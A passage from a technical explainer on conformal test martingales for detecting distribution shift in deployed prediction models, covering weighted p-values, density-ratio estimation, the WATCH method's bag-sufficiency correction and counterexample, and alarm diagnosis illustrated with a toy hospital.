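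In 50 runs of each scenario, the martingale's wealth did not grow when the shift was present from the first case. The cases all came from the same shifted distribution, so they were exchangeable, and there were no earlier data to compare them with. When 100 cases from the original distribution came first, some runs raised an alarm, but most did not.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also simulated gradual drifts. The percentage of class 1 rose in small steps from 10% to 45% in a benign drift and from 50% to 85% in a harmful one. The martingales behaved much the same in both. Error in this set-up is a linear function of the class 1 percentage, so both drifts raised the error rate by about nine points. The harmful drift started from a higher error rate, but a martingale that learns what is normal from the stream itself cannot detect that difference. The martingales detected drift consistently only when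 it was sharper, with the percentage rising from 10% to 90% in steps of 20 points.

Much of this failure comes from the lack of calibration data. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk and colleagues ran each martingale over about 1,100 calibration cases before the first new one. A monitor like that, or one with a fixed calibration set like the toy hospital's, can detect a shift that was present on the first day of deployment. It could also detect that the harmful drift began at an unusually high error rate. It would still have no threshold for tolerable loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas include one in their method, which tests the risk directly.

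Some of the difficulty with early changes would remain under any method. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas consider detectors that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, whatever the distribution of the data. If the change comes after a fixed number of cases, say 100, then for some changes the chance of detection is no better than about α, however long the monitor runs. Longer monitoring adds only cases from after the change, so the changed stream still differs only in its first 100 cases from a stream that followed the new distribution from the start. On that second stream, the detector's chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α.

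### What each score makes visible

A martingale responds to changes in whatever its score measures. Vovk and colleagues argue that scores based on prediction error are suited to deciding when to retrain, because if a model is robust to a moderate covariate shift, its errors don't change, so there is no alarm and no need to retrain. This argument holds only if the distribution of errors stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. The toy model fails this condition because it is much more accurate for young patients than for old ones. Many real models are also more accurate for some groups than for others.

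Their experiments on wine do show some connection between alarms and lost accuracy. They trained four kinds of model to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. The neural network lost the most accuracy, and its martingale grew fastest. But this compares only four models on one data set, and the form of the score mattered about as much as the model. In a later test with 1,000 simulations, a random forest monitored by its signed errors (actual minus predicted quality) needed a median of 70 red wines to raise an alarm under the Ville rule. With absolute errors it needed 222. For a support vector model the figures were 156 and 720, and with absolute errors at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm on the 1,000 red wines.

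The absolute error discards the sign, so it cannot distinguish a model that has begun to overrate wines from one that has begun to underrate them. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas quantify such losses. The divergence between the score distributions is never larger than the divergence between the full data distributions, and the two are equal only if the score preserves the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely each case has become.

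The toy hospital loses most of its evidence this way. In the harmful scenario, a high score has become four times as likely for a young patient and no more likely for an old one, but the score doesn't record age. The old patients' high scores therefore dilute the evidence from the young. A score that separated the two groups could raise the best possible growth rate from 0.0498 to 0.156 and cut the ideal time to an alarm from 92 patients to about 30. But the hospital would have to know beforehand which group would change, or learn it from the stream.

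### Martingales that use only the inputs

A score can also leave out the label. For example, Vovk and colleagues scored each wine by the distance from its chemical profile to the nearest example in the training data. A martingale built on such distances is called an *input-only martingale*. It has the same false-alarm guarantee as any other conformal test martingale, and it can run without waiting for labels.

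This was the fastest of the monitors they compared, with a median delay of 29 wines. The large chemical differences between red and white wines help explain its speed. Theory also favours such scores when only the inputs change. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) proves that under a pure covariate shift, the score that moves the average p-value furthest is the density ratio, which measures how much more common an input is after the shift than before it and does not depend on the label.

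In the toy hospital, the density ratio is 1.8 for a young patient and 0.2 for an old one, so a score that records only the age group works as well as any other. If old patients get the higher score, their p-values lie between 0 and 0.5, and those of young patients lie between 0.5 and 1. When 90% of patients are young, the average p-value is 0.70, and the linear bet reaches a wealth of 100 after about 28 patients. In the harmful scenario, the mix of ages doesn't change, so the p-values stay uniform and the martingale loses wealth as it would with no shift. The input-only martingale therefore flags the shift that helps patients very quickly but cannot detect the one that hurts them. It is useful for showing whether the inputs have changed, and WATCH runs one alongside its main monitor for that purpose.

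A monitor that ignores the label can still miss some changes in the inputs. For example, the distance to the nearest training example is useless in the toy hospital, because the training data contain patients of both age groups and the distance is zero for everyone. More generally, this score changes when cases move into regions that the training data cover more or less densely, but it can miss a change in the balance between regions that are equally well covered.

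### Martingales within each label

*Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) instead compares each case only with earlier cases that have the same label. A *label-conditional p-value* is an ordinary conformal p-value computed among those cases alone. With handwritten digits, for example, the method ranks a new 8 only among the 8s. These p-values stay independent and uniform as long as the examples with each label are exchangeable among themselves, whatever order the labels come in. In handwritten English text, a "q" is nearly always followed by a "u", but the monitor would still be valid if the writer's way of forming each character did not change.

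Vovk uses "concept shift" differently, for a change in the distribution of inputs given the label. In his sense, a new strain of flu that causes different symptoms is a concept shift, and a winter wave of ordinary flu is a label shift. In the sense used here, the winter wave is usually a concept shift too, but label-conditional martingales are designed not to detect it. The term also needs care in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), which looks for "concept shift" using the distance from each example to its nearest neighbour with the same label.

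Vovk adds a second martingale whose scores depend only on the labels. Under exchangeability, its p-values are independent of the label-conditional ones if the two use separate random numbers to break ties. The proof reveals each case in two steps, first the label and then the input, and shows that each step determines one p-value and leaves the other uniform. The product of the two martingales is therefore also a valid martingale, and its logarithm is the sum of the evidence from the labels and the evidence from the inputs given the labels.

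On the 9,298 handwritten digits, the best earlier standard martingale ended above 10¹⁸. With the same score, the label-conditional martingale reached about 10¹⁰, gaining nearly all of it on the last 2,007 digits, which had originally been a separate test set. The label martingale ended higher than the standard one. Vovk then chose different scores for the label and label-conditional martingales and obtained a product of about 5 × 10⁴³.

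However, the split of evidence between the two martingales depends on the score. On the same digits, a small change to the score made the label-conditional martingale much stronger and the label martingale weaker, so the split doesn't measure how much of each shift the data contain. Vovk acknowledges that he chose the betting parameters because they worked well on these digits. He also acknowledges using the same random seed for both martingales, which strictly speaking breaks the condition that their random numbers be separate, but he expects the effect to be small because the results hardly depend on the seed.

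Vovk points out that the method can condition on any property with finitely many values, such as a patient's sex, instead of the label. In the toy hospital, the natural choice is the age group. If the hospital ranks young patients only against young patients and old against old, every p-value stays uniform despite the influx of young people, and the false-alarm guarantee holds however the mix of ages changes. The hospital can still detect the concept shift. If it splits its starting wealth equally between a martingale for each age group and bets on small p-values in both, the young patients' half has to grow by a factor of 200 for the total to reach 100. That takes about 57 young patients, or 113 patients in all, compared with 163 for the pooled martingale.

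Conditioning on age also hides harm caused by the age mix. If 87.5% of patients are old, coverage drops to 55%, yet the p-values within each age group stay uniform. Every group also needs its own calibration cases, which is impractical when patient records contain dozens of measurements, because conditioning on all of them would divide the hospital's patients into groups of one. Weighted p-values avoid the need for groups by adjusting how much each calibration case counts.

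## Weighting the p-values so that an expected shift raises no alarm

A hospital whose patients have become younger can correct for the change without dividing them into groups. When it ranks a new score, it can give young patients in the calibration set more weight and old ones less, so that the weighted set has the same mix of ages as the new arrivals. If the mix of ages is all that has changed, the new scores then no longer look unusual.

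With n earlier scores and a new score sₙ₊₁, the *weighted p-value* is

p = Σ wᵢ · ( I(sᵢ > sₙ₊₁) + θ · I(sᵢ = sₙ₊₁) )

The sum runs over all n + 1 scores, including the new one. I(…) is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ add up to 1, and θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, as before. If every weight is 1/(n + 1), the formula gives the ordinary conformal p-value.

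In the earlier example, five forecasts of hospital stays missed by 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 days, and the sixth missed by 4. With θ = 0.6, the ordinary p-value was about 0.37. Suppose the earlier misses of 4 and 5 days belonged to old patients, and all the other patients, including the new one, are young. If a young patient counts nine times as much as an old one, the total weight is 4 × 9 + 2 × 1 = 38, and the weighted p-value is (1 + 0.6 × (1 + 9))/38, or about 0.18. The new miss looks more unusual because both large earlier misses came from a kind of patient that has become rare.

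### The ideal weights

Suppose someone drops the n + 1 patient files on the floor and loses their order. The *ideal weight* of a file is the probability, given the contents of the whole pile, that it belongs to the newest patient:

wᵢ = P( newest observation = zᵢ | the unordered collection of all n + 1 values )

Here zᵢ is the input and label of case i. The unordered collection is called the *bag*, and it can contain the same value more than once.

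With these weights, the p-value is uniform for the same reason as an ordinary one, although the n + 1 intervals now differ in length. Each interval is as long as the weight of its file, and the p-value falls in it with exactly that probability.

To calculate the ideal weights, one needs the joint density f, which gives the relative probability of each complete sequence. Then

wᵢ = (sum of f over all orders that end with zᵢ) / (sum of f over all orders)

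Under exchangeability, f has the same value for every order, so the weight is the fraction of orders that end with zᵢ. Of the (n + 1)! orders, n! end with zᵢ, so the weight is n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1).

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used this calculation to give a new proof that conformal prediction sets reach their target coverage. Their proof uses exchangeability only to make all orders equally likely, so they could replace it with a weaker condition, *weighted exchangeability*. Under this condition, the joint density is a product of one factor for each position in the sequence and a remainder that doesn't depend on the order. Independent draws from different distributions meet the condition if the later distributions produce only values that were possible under the first.

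The fraction itself requires even fewer assumptions. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) point out that it follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds for any joint density. On their account, assumptions such as exchangeability only make the sums computable. Without them, the hospital would have to know the probability of every possible sequence, and just 20 files can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

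### From ideal weights to density ratios

Under covariate shift, most of the fraction cancels. Suppose the n calibration cases come from the original distribution, with density P(x) · P(y|x), and the new case comes from the shifted one, with density Q(x) · P(y|x). The density ratio is r(x) = Q(x)/P(x), so the density of the new case is r(x) times what it would have been before the shift. The joint density of any order is therefore

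(original densities of all n + 1 cases, multiplied together) × r(input of the last case)

The product of the original densities is the same for every order and cancels. What remains is

wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / ( r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ₊₁) )

The weights don't depend on the labels because P(y|x) is the same before and after the change. A concept shift alters P(y|x), so these weights are no longer the ideal ones.

For the toy hospital's influx of young patients, the density ratio is 1.8 for a young patient and 0.2 for an old one. Suppose three files are on the floor, two from young patients and one from an old patient, and only the newest dates from after the change. The probability that the old patient's file is the newest is 0.2/(1.8 + 1.8 + 0.2), or about 5%. With equal weights, it would be 33%.

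The p-values depend only on the relative sizes of the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues note that an unknown constant in the density ratio cancels, so a hospital gets the same p-values whether it gives young and old patients weights of 9 and 1 or 1.8 and 0.2.

The weights can also stay simple when a record contains dozens of measurements. If only the age mix changes, and measurements at each age are distributed as before, the density ratio for the whole record equals the ratio for age alone. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a related case with two hospitals. One has labelled records and makes predictions for the other, which can't share a sensitive attribute of its patients. If only that attribute's distribution differs between the hospitals, the second hospital needs to reveal only how common the attribute is. When many measurements shift in their own right, the weights require estimating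 a ratio over all of them, which is much harder.

Other assumptions about the shift lead to other weights. For label shift, the weight is the label's frequency after the change divided by its frequency before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* attributes this variant to Podkopaev and Ramdas.

The simple formula is exact for the first case after the change. For later cases, the ideal weights have to account for several shifted cases in the same bag, and WATCH approximates them.

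### The influx of young patients again

Suppose the toy hospital's calibration set contains 1,000 patients from before the change, half of them young. The weights change their numbers as follows:

| Calibration patients | Number | Weight of each | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, high score | 50 | 1.8 | 90 |
| Young, low score | 450 | 1.8 | 810 |
| Old, high score | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Old, low score | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |

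Of the 1,000 patients, 300 have a high score. With weights, they count as 140, or 14%, which is also the share of high scores among the new arrivals. (The new patient's own weight is too small to matter here.) A new patient with a high score now gets a p-value between 0 and 0.14, and one with a low score gets a p-value between 0.14 and 1. Since 14% of the new patients' p-values fall in the lower interval and 86% in the upper one, the p-values are uniform again.

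The bet on large p-values, which took the standard martingale to 100 after about 102 patients, is now fair. It multiplies wealth by an average of 0.57 after a high score and 1.07 after a low one, so the overall average is 0.14 × 0.57 + 0.86 × 1.07 = 1. Wealth shrinks at the same rate as it would without the shift.

The weights don't hide a concept shift, and they can expose one that the standard martingale would largely miss. Suppose that 90% of patients are now young and that the chance of a high score for a young patient has also risen from 0.1 to 0.4. The overall share of high scores is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 41%. The standard martingale ignores the change in age mix and compares this with the original 30%. The weighted martingale compares it with 14%, the share expected under the new age mix without the concept shift. With the bet on small p-values, the standard martingale typically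 needs about 530 patients to reach 100, and the weighted one needs about 57. If the age mix doesn't change, the density ratio is 1 for everyone and the two martingales are identical.

Weighting has a cost in precision. Old patients make up half of the calibration set but contribute only a tenth of the weight, so much of what the set could reveal about typical scores goes unused. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this loss with a common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*:

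(sum of the density ratios)² / (sum of their squares)

For the toy hospital this gives 1,000²/1,640, so the 1,000 weighted patients are equivalent to about 610 unweighted ones. The loss grows as the shift becomes more extreme. If a new patient belongs to a group that was almost absent from the calibration set, her weight can exceed the combined weight of all the other patients. Most of the sum in the p-value then comes from θ times her weight, so the p-value is mostly random and contains little information about her score.

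### Shifts that harm the original prediction sets

The weights remove evidence of harmful covariate shifts as well as benign ones. In the earlier case where 87.5% of patients are old and coverage drops to 55%, the density ratio is 1.75 for an old patient and 0.25 for a young one. The weighted share of high scores matches the share among the new patients, so the p-values are uniform despite the drop in coverage.

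This is acceptable only if the hospital also uses the weights in its prediction sets. A weighted prediction set takes its cutoff from the weighted calibration scores, so it widens when difficult cases become more common.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They set a target coverage of 90% and simulated a covariate shift by oversampling some kinds of measurement in the test data. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary prediction sets covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. Sets weighted with the true density ratio covered 90.8%, but their coverage varied more from split to split. The extra variation arises because weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration sample. Ordinary sets built from a calibration sample of that smaller size varied almost exactly as much.

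The experiment used a single small data set with five input variables, and the shift followed a simple formula that the researchers chose. It shows that the correction works when the ratio is right, but the ratio isn't known for a deployed model.

### What the weighted martingale tests

The null hypothesis of the weighted martingale has two parts, and both must be true:

- the distribution of the label given the input has not changed;
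- the density ratio behind the weights is correct.

The hypothesis also includes the assumption that cases are independent draws, before and after the change. It doesn't specify the inputs' original distribution or how labels depend on the inputs. If the hospital has a density ratio, it can therefore test the hypothesis without a model of its patients.

When wealth reaches the threshold, the hospital has evidence that some part of this null hypothesis is false. There may have been a concept shift, but the weights may also be wrong. Suppose the influx of young patients ends and the age mix returns to 50% young, but the hospital keeps using the weights 1.8 and 0.2. The share of high scores returns to 30%, while the share in the weighted calibration set is still 14%. With the bet on small p-values, wealth typically reaches 100 after about 155 patients, even though the patient population is the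 same as before the influx. The alarm still correctly rejects the null hypothesis, because the density ratio is now 1 for everyone.

*Correct* here means exactly correct. If the hospital assumes that 90% of its patients are young and the true figure is 88%, the share of high scores is 14.8% instead of the expected 14%. The difference hardly matters to anyone who relies on the predictions, but a martingale can accumulate evidence from it indefinitely. The best possible bet on these p-values would raise wealth to 100 after roughly 18,000 patients. A small error in the weights is therefore harmless in a short deployment but can raise a clinically unimportant alarm in a long one.

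For prediction sets, the user has to assume that the same two conditions hold. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the method of Tibshirani and colleagues requires the shift to be a covariate shift and the density ratio, often a function of many variables, to be known or well approximated. The weighted martingale tests these assumptions on incoming labelled cases. Even someone who cares only about the prediction sets can use it to detect that their weights have stopped working. WATCH estimates the density ratio and updates the estimate as new cases arrive.

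### Why the p-values must also be independent

The bets are fair, and the false-alarm guarantees hold, only if the p-values are independent as well as uniform. If the first p-value is uniform and every later one is a copy of it, each is uniform on its own, but a bettor who sees that the first is 0.1 knows all the rest and can profit from every later bet.

For weighted p-values, the WATCH paper ensures this with a condition called *bag sufficiency*. Each observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. In symbols, for every t,

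Zₜ is independent of (Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁), given the bag {Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁}

A hospital that opens a geriatric ward after its hundredth elderly patient can satisfy the condition, since the change depends only on how many elderly patients it has had. An infection that passes from each patient to the next in the same bed would violate it, because what happens to a patient depends on who had the bed just before.

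The condition also allows some kinds of feedback. In their 2024 paper, Prinster and colleagues studied models that influence their own data, for example by choosing which protein to test next based on earlier results. Such a stream can be bag-sufficient if the choice depends only on which results have come in. If the model learns from the results one at a time, its choice may also depend on their order, and then the condition can fail.

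The main theorem of the WATCH paper is that the weighted p-values are independent and uniform on [0,1] if the data are bag-sufficient and the weights are the ideal ones. The bets and alarm rules of the standard martingale then work unchanged and keep their false-alarm guarantees.

The proof is by induction and, like the one for ordinary p-values, goes backwards in time. The induction hypothesis is that the first t − 1 p-values are independent and uniform given the bag of the first t − 1 observations. The induction step shows that the same holds with t in place of t − 1.

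If we know the bag of all t values but not their order, the latest p-value is uniform, by the argument with the intervals. Once we also know which value came last, the latest p-value depends only on its random number θ, while the earlier p-values depend on the order of the remaining t − 1 values and on their own random numbers.

The one remaining danger is that the last value gives away something about the order of the others. The probability of an order together with the last value is

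P(order of the first t − 1 values) × P(last value | that order)

Bag sufficiency makes P(last value | that order) the same for every order of the same bag, so it cancels when we compare orders. Seeing the last value therefore doesn't change how likely each order of the earlier values is, given their bag. By the induction assumption, the earlier p-values are independent and uniform whatever the last value was, so the latest p-value is independent of them. For t = 1 there are no earlier p-values, and the interval argument is enough.

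### The correction and its counterexample

The first four versions of the WATCH paper stated the theorem for any joint distribution, without requiring bag sufficiency. That statement is false. The fifth version adds the condition and gives a counterexample to the original theorem. WATCH reports that its authors found the gap by reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, which also helped them draft the counterexample. It also reports that they checked all the mathematics themselves.

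The counterexample uses three observations, each 0 or 1, with the value itself as the score. The first two are independent tosses of a fair coin. The third is another fair toss if the first two are equal, and repeats the second if they differ. This violates bag sufficiency because the sequence 0, 1 is always followed by 1 and the sequence 1, 0 is always followed by 0, although both have the same bag.

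The ideal weights follow from the probabilities of the sequences. Suppose the final bag contains two 0s and one 1. It came from either 0, 0, 1, which has probability 1/8, or 1, 0, 0, which has probability 1/4. The order 0, 1, 0 never occurs. So the newest value is 1 with probability (1/8)/(3/8) = 1/3, and the two 0s share the other 2/3. If the newest value is 1, the third p-value lies between 0 and 1/3, and if it is 0, the p-value lies between 1/3 and 1. The bag with two 1s works the same way in reverse. Ordinary conformal p-values use these same weights, so an unusual choice of weights doesn't cause the problem.

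The table shows the range in which each p-value falls for each possible sequence. The p-values are uniform within these ranges. The table omits the first p-value, which is always θ.

| Sequence | Probability | Second p-value | Third p-value | Probability if the second p-value is below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1/3 | 1/8 |
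| 0, 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | 1/8 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1/8 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/8 |

Over all six sequences, each p-value is exactly uniform. But suppose a bettor sees that the second p-value is below 1/2. That rules out the sequence 1, 0, 0 and doubles the probability of 0, 1, 1, which tends to produce a small third p-value. With the probabilities in the last column, the average third p-value is

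1/8 × (1/2 + 1/6 + 5/6 + 1/2) + 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/12

The linear bet on small p-values has the betting function 1.5 − p, so its expected factor is 1.5 − 5/12 = 13/12. The bettor gains 8.3% on average, even though the weights are ideal and the data follow the assumed distribution exactly. If the second p-value is above 1/2, a bet on a large third p-value has the same expected gain.

The expected wealth in this game rises above 1, so the wealth is not a martingale and Ville's inequality no longer applies. This happens even though the bettor looks only at past p-values and never at the scores, the restriction that kept the game fair under exchangeability. In the counterexample, the second p-value gives information about the order of the first two values, and that order affects the third.

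None of this can happen under the covariate-shift null hypothesis that WATCH tests in practice. Under that hypothesis, the observations are independent, and the distribution of each depends only on whether it comes before or after the change. Neither the past values nor their order affect the next one, so bag sufficiency holds automatically. The WATCH paper therefore leaves its experiments and practical claims unchanged.

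The correction limits how others can use the theorem. The original statement seemed to allow a weighted martingale for any null hypothesis whose ideal weights can be computed, including a time series in which each value depends on the one before. For such a series, the weights can make each p-value individually uniform and still leave the false-alarm guarantee invalid. The coverage guarantee in the 2024 paper by Prinster, Stanton and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it concerns one prediction at a time and doesn't need successive p-values to be independent.

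### The link to online compression models

Vovk (2003), in *Well-Calibrated Predictions from Online Compression Models*, had already made a similar generalization, replacing exchangeability with the weaker assumption that the data agree with an *online compression model*. Such a model consists of a summary of the data that can be updated with each new case, and a set of backward probabilities, which describe what the latest case and the previous summary may have been, given the current summary. In the exchangeability model, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains, the summary is the bag. Vovk (2024), in *The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing*, gives another example for normally distributed data, where the summary consists of the sum of the observations and the sum of their squares. If the data agree with the model, p-values computed from the backward probabilities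 are independent and uniform. Weighted p-values fit this scheme with the bag as the summary and the ideal weights as the backward probabilities. Bag sufficiency then requires that the bag leave out nothing about the past that matters for the next case. The WATCH paper suggests that its theorem may be related to Vovk's general result but doesn't attempt a formal derivation. It also says that no earlier work is known to have used these models to test for covariate shift online.

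Independence fails in the counterexample because the bag leaves out the order of the first two values. A summary that recorded the complete order would restore independence, but it would make the monitor useless. The summary would reveal which case came last, so that case would have a weight of 1 and every p-value would equal θ. The p-values would then be independent and uniform however much the data changed, so betting against them could not reveal a change.

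## How WATCH adapts to mild covariate shift and diagnoses an alarm

Calculating the toy hospital's weights of 1.8 and 0.2 required knowing how the mix of ages had changed. In a real deployment, the monitor has to infer this from incoming records. WATCH uses a second martingale to detect the change and a classifier to estimate the density ratio.

### Deciding when to adapt

At deployment, every case in the calibration set has the same weight, so WATCH's main martingale starts as a standard conformal test martingale. New labelled cases join the calibration set as they arrive. A second martingale runs alongside it and uses only the inputs, with a score based on each input's distance from its nearest neighbour. When the second martingale's wealth crosses a threshold the user set in advance, WATCH begins to adapt.

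This works only if the input-only martingale crosses its threshold before the main one raises an alarm. In the toy hospital, the input-only martingale typically reaches 100 about 28 patients into the influx of young people, when the main one has grown to only about 3.5. But if the change doesn't affect the input-only score, adaptation never starts, and the main martingale raises the same unnecessary alarm as a standard one.

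A lower threshold starts the adaptation sooner, but also makes it more likely to start when there has been no shift. Starting it unnecessarily should do little harm, because the true density ratio is then 1 everywhere and a good estimate will stay close to 1.

WATCH freezes the calibration set once adaptation begins. Prinster and colleagues do this to save computation, but it also keeps most of the shifted cases out of the set. By then, the set already includes the first 28 patients after the change, treated as if they came from the old population, but they have little effect among more than 1,000 records.

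### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is accurate about its own uncertainty, its odds give the density ratio r(x), up to a constant:

P(new | x) / P(old | x) = (number of new cases / number of old cases) · r(x)

Suppose the toy hospital has 1,000 past records, half of them from young patients, and 200 new ones, 180 of them from young patients. The odds that a young patient's record is new are 180/500, or 0.36. For an old patient they are 20/500, or 0.04. Multiplying both by 1,000/200 gives the density ratios of 1.8 and 0.2. The hospital could skip the multiplication, because only relative weights matter.

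The classifier needs only inputs, so unlike the main martingale it can learn from a patient on the day of admission.

WATCH updates the estimate with each new case, and early estimates are rough. After 25 new patients, the observed share of young patients typically differs from the true 90% by about six percentage points. If the observed share is 84%, the weighted calibration set leads the hospital to expect high scores from 16.4% of new patients instead of 14%. An error of that size matters little over a few dozen patients, and by then the estimate has usually improved. With a larger shift or more complicated inputs, the early errors can be large enough to look like harm. Prinster and colleagues call a shift *moderate* if the weights fail at first for lack of data but succeed later.

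### Weights when many new cases have arrived

The simple weight formula is no longer exact once several new cases have arrived. For the tenth case, the ideal weight has to account for every way of choosing which ten of the 1,010 files on the floor are the new ones. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways, far too many to add up one by one.

WATCH sidesteps this by leaving the other new cases out. It compares the newest case only with the frozen calibration set, so the weight of case i is

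wᵢ = r̂(xᵢ) / ( sum of r̂ over the calibration set + r̂(newest input) )

where r̂ is the current estimate of the density ratio. The weighted p-value then follows from the usual formula, the Composite Jumper bets on it, and the user applies either the Ville rule or the Shiryaev–Roberts rule to the resulting wealth.

### When one new case outweighs the calibration set

Some covariate shifts are too severe for any weights to help. Suppose only 2 of the toy hospital's 1,000 calibration patients were old, but 87.5% of new patients are old. The density ratio for an old patient is then 0.875/0.002 = 437.5. The calibration patients' weights sum to 1,000, so when a new patient is old, that patient has 437.5/1,437.5, or about 30.4%, of the total weight.

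This patient's prediction set contains every possible label. To reach 70% coverage, the set needs a cutoff with at least 70% of the total weight at or below it. The hospital doesn't know the new patient's score when it makes the prediction, so the method treats that score as infinitely large. The calibration patients account for only 69.6% of the weight, so no finite cutoff is high enough. The set contains every label whenever the new case's share of the weight is at least one minus the target coverage. With the more common target of 90%, a share of 10% is enough.

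A prediction set that contains every label always contains the right one, so coverage looks excellent even though the prediction is useless. Correct weights would also keep the p-values uniform, so the martingale would stay low. WATCH therefore penalizes each such case by setting the random number θ to zero, so that the p-value counts only the scores strictly larger than the new one. If there are no ties with other scores, this lowers the p-value by half the new case's share of the weight on average. If every new case had a share of 30.4%, the average p-value would fall from 0.5 to about 0.35, and the bet on small p-values would gain about 15% per case in expectation.

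The guarantee requires uniform p-values, and the penalty makes them non-uniform by design. Penalized p-values can therefore set off an alarm even if the density ratio is exactly right and labels depend on inputs as before, and Ville's inequality doesn't limit how often this happens. Such an alarm is still useful because it means that the calibration data contain too few similar cases for an informative prediction.

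### The diagnosis rule

When the main martingale raises an alarm, the state of the input-only martingale suggests the cause:

| Input-only martingale | Main martingale | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| has fired | quiet | mild covariate shift, which the weights have corrected |
| has fired | alarm | covariate shift too severe to adapt to |
| quiet | alarm | concept shift |

In the toy hospital, the influx of young patients produces the first row. Worsening predictions for young patients produce the third row, since the scores change while the mix of ages stays the same. The second row fits the hospital that calibrated on almost no old patients and then admitted mostly old ones, although a concept shift combined with a change in the inputs can produce the same pattern.

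In the table, "mild" refers to shifts that Prinster and colleagues count as benign, meaning that the *weighted* prediction sets keep exactly their target coverage at every level without including every label. They count excess coverage as harmful too, because the sets are then wider than necessary. Under the earlier definition, a shift is harmful only if coverage falls. Whether a shift is benign in their sense also depends partly on the monitor, so the same change in patients can be benign with a good classifier and harmful with a poor one.

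To test the diagnosis rule, Prinster and colleagues created three shifts in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey and ran each 200 times with different random seeds. Under a mild covariate shift, the input-only martingale reached a large value while the main one stayed below its threshold. Under an extreme covariate shift both rose, and under a concept shift only the main one did. These results are averages over the 200 runs, so they show that the rule works for the typical run but not how often a single run would lead to the wrong diagnosis.

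### The gap left by a frozen calibration set

The theorem that weighted p-values are independent and uniform assumes that each p-value uses all the data so far. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that, once the calibration set is frozen, the theorem directly applies only to the first case after adaptation begins. The later p-values all use the same calibration patients, so they depend on one another, as in a standard martingale with a fixed calibration set.

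One remedy is to draw fresh calibration data for each new case, which makes the p-values independent again but uses up many labelled records. The batches could be small, since with ten fresh records per patient and equal weights, the average p-value after a change would still move ten elevenths as far from 0.5 as with a very large calibration set. But even then, the toy hospital's 1,000 records would last for only 100 patients, and the linear bet typically needs about 163 patients to detect the concept shift among the young.

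WATCH relies on the other remedy, which is to assume that the calibration set is large enough to be treated as exact. The null hypothesis then has a third condition, that the distribution of the calibration scores equals the true distribution of scores before the change. No finite set meets this condition perfectly, so the monitor can run for only a limited time before the error shows. With n equally weighted calibration cases, the typical chance error lets the best possible bet gain about 1/(2n) in log wealth per case, so wealth reaches 100 after roughly 9n cases. For the toy hospital that is about 9,000 patients, or fewer when weights reduce the effective sample size. Ten times as many calibration records would let the monitor run ten times as long.

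An alarm for this reason is still meaningful, because prediction sets built from unrepresentative calibration scores also miss their target coverage, though perhaps by too little to matter.

Newer work deals with the problem by changing the bet. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe a method that Shaer and colleagues proposed earlier the same year. It puts a confidence band around the calibration scores and taxes every bet in proportion to the width of the band:

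h(p) = 1 + κ · ( λ(p − 0.5) − |λ| · b )

Here λ, between −1 and 1, is the size and direction of the bet, b is the largest error the band allows, and κ is a scaling constant that keeps the factor nonnegative. A bet gains on average only if the mean p-value differs from 0.5 by more than b, so a chance error within the band produces no average gain.

The correction b is larger when the calibration set is smaller. For 1,000 calibration cases and a band with a 5% chance of failing, b is about 0.043. In the toy hospital's harmful scenario, the average p-value is 0.425, which is 0.075 below 0.5, so the correction removes more than half of the expected gain. Because the band itself can fail, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a threshold of 100 is at most about 6%, compared with 1% for p-values that are truly independent and uniform.

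Liu and colleagues simplify the choice of bets, but only for unweighted scores. In WATCH, a tax would also have to account for errors in the estimated density ratio, which neither remedy removes.

### Adaptation on survey data

The main test of adaptation also used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which has 33,005 records with 107 features each. Prinster and colleagues trained a neural network on a third of the records and calibrated on another third. They then drew 3,000 test cases one at a time from the rest, the first 500 at random. After that, they made younger and better-educated people much more likely to be drawn by selecting each record with probability proportional to exp(5 · h(x)), where h(x) measures how young and well educated the person is. They expected this shift to be benign because young people tend to have fewer and less variable health problems.

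The standard martingale raised an alarm even though this shift improved the coverage of the unweighted prediction sets. On average over 200 seeds, the weighted martingale raised no alarm under either the Ville or the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, and its p-values stayed roughly uniform after the change. The weighted prediction sets became narrower while their coverage stayed close to the 90% target, so users got more precise predictions instead of coverage above the target.

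Prinster and colleagues found similar results on two other data sets. One covers bicycle rentals, with a shift towards cold and windy days. The other covers superconducting materials, with the inputs shifted along the main direction of variation in the training data.

The survey experiment was favourable to a frozen calibration set. It had about 11,000 calibration records, so by the rule of thumb above, a typical chance error would become visible only after some 100,000 cases (fewer with unequal weights). The test ended 2,500 cases after the change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how WATCH behaves with a few hundred calibration records, which may be all that a single hospital ward has.

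### Adaptation on corrupted images

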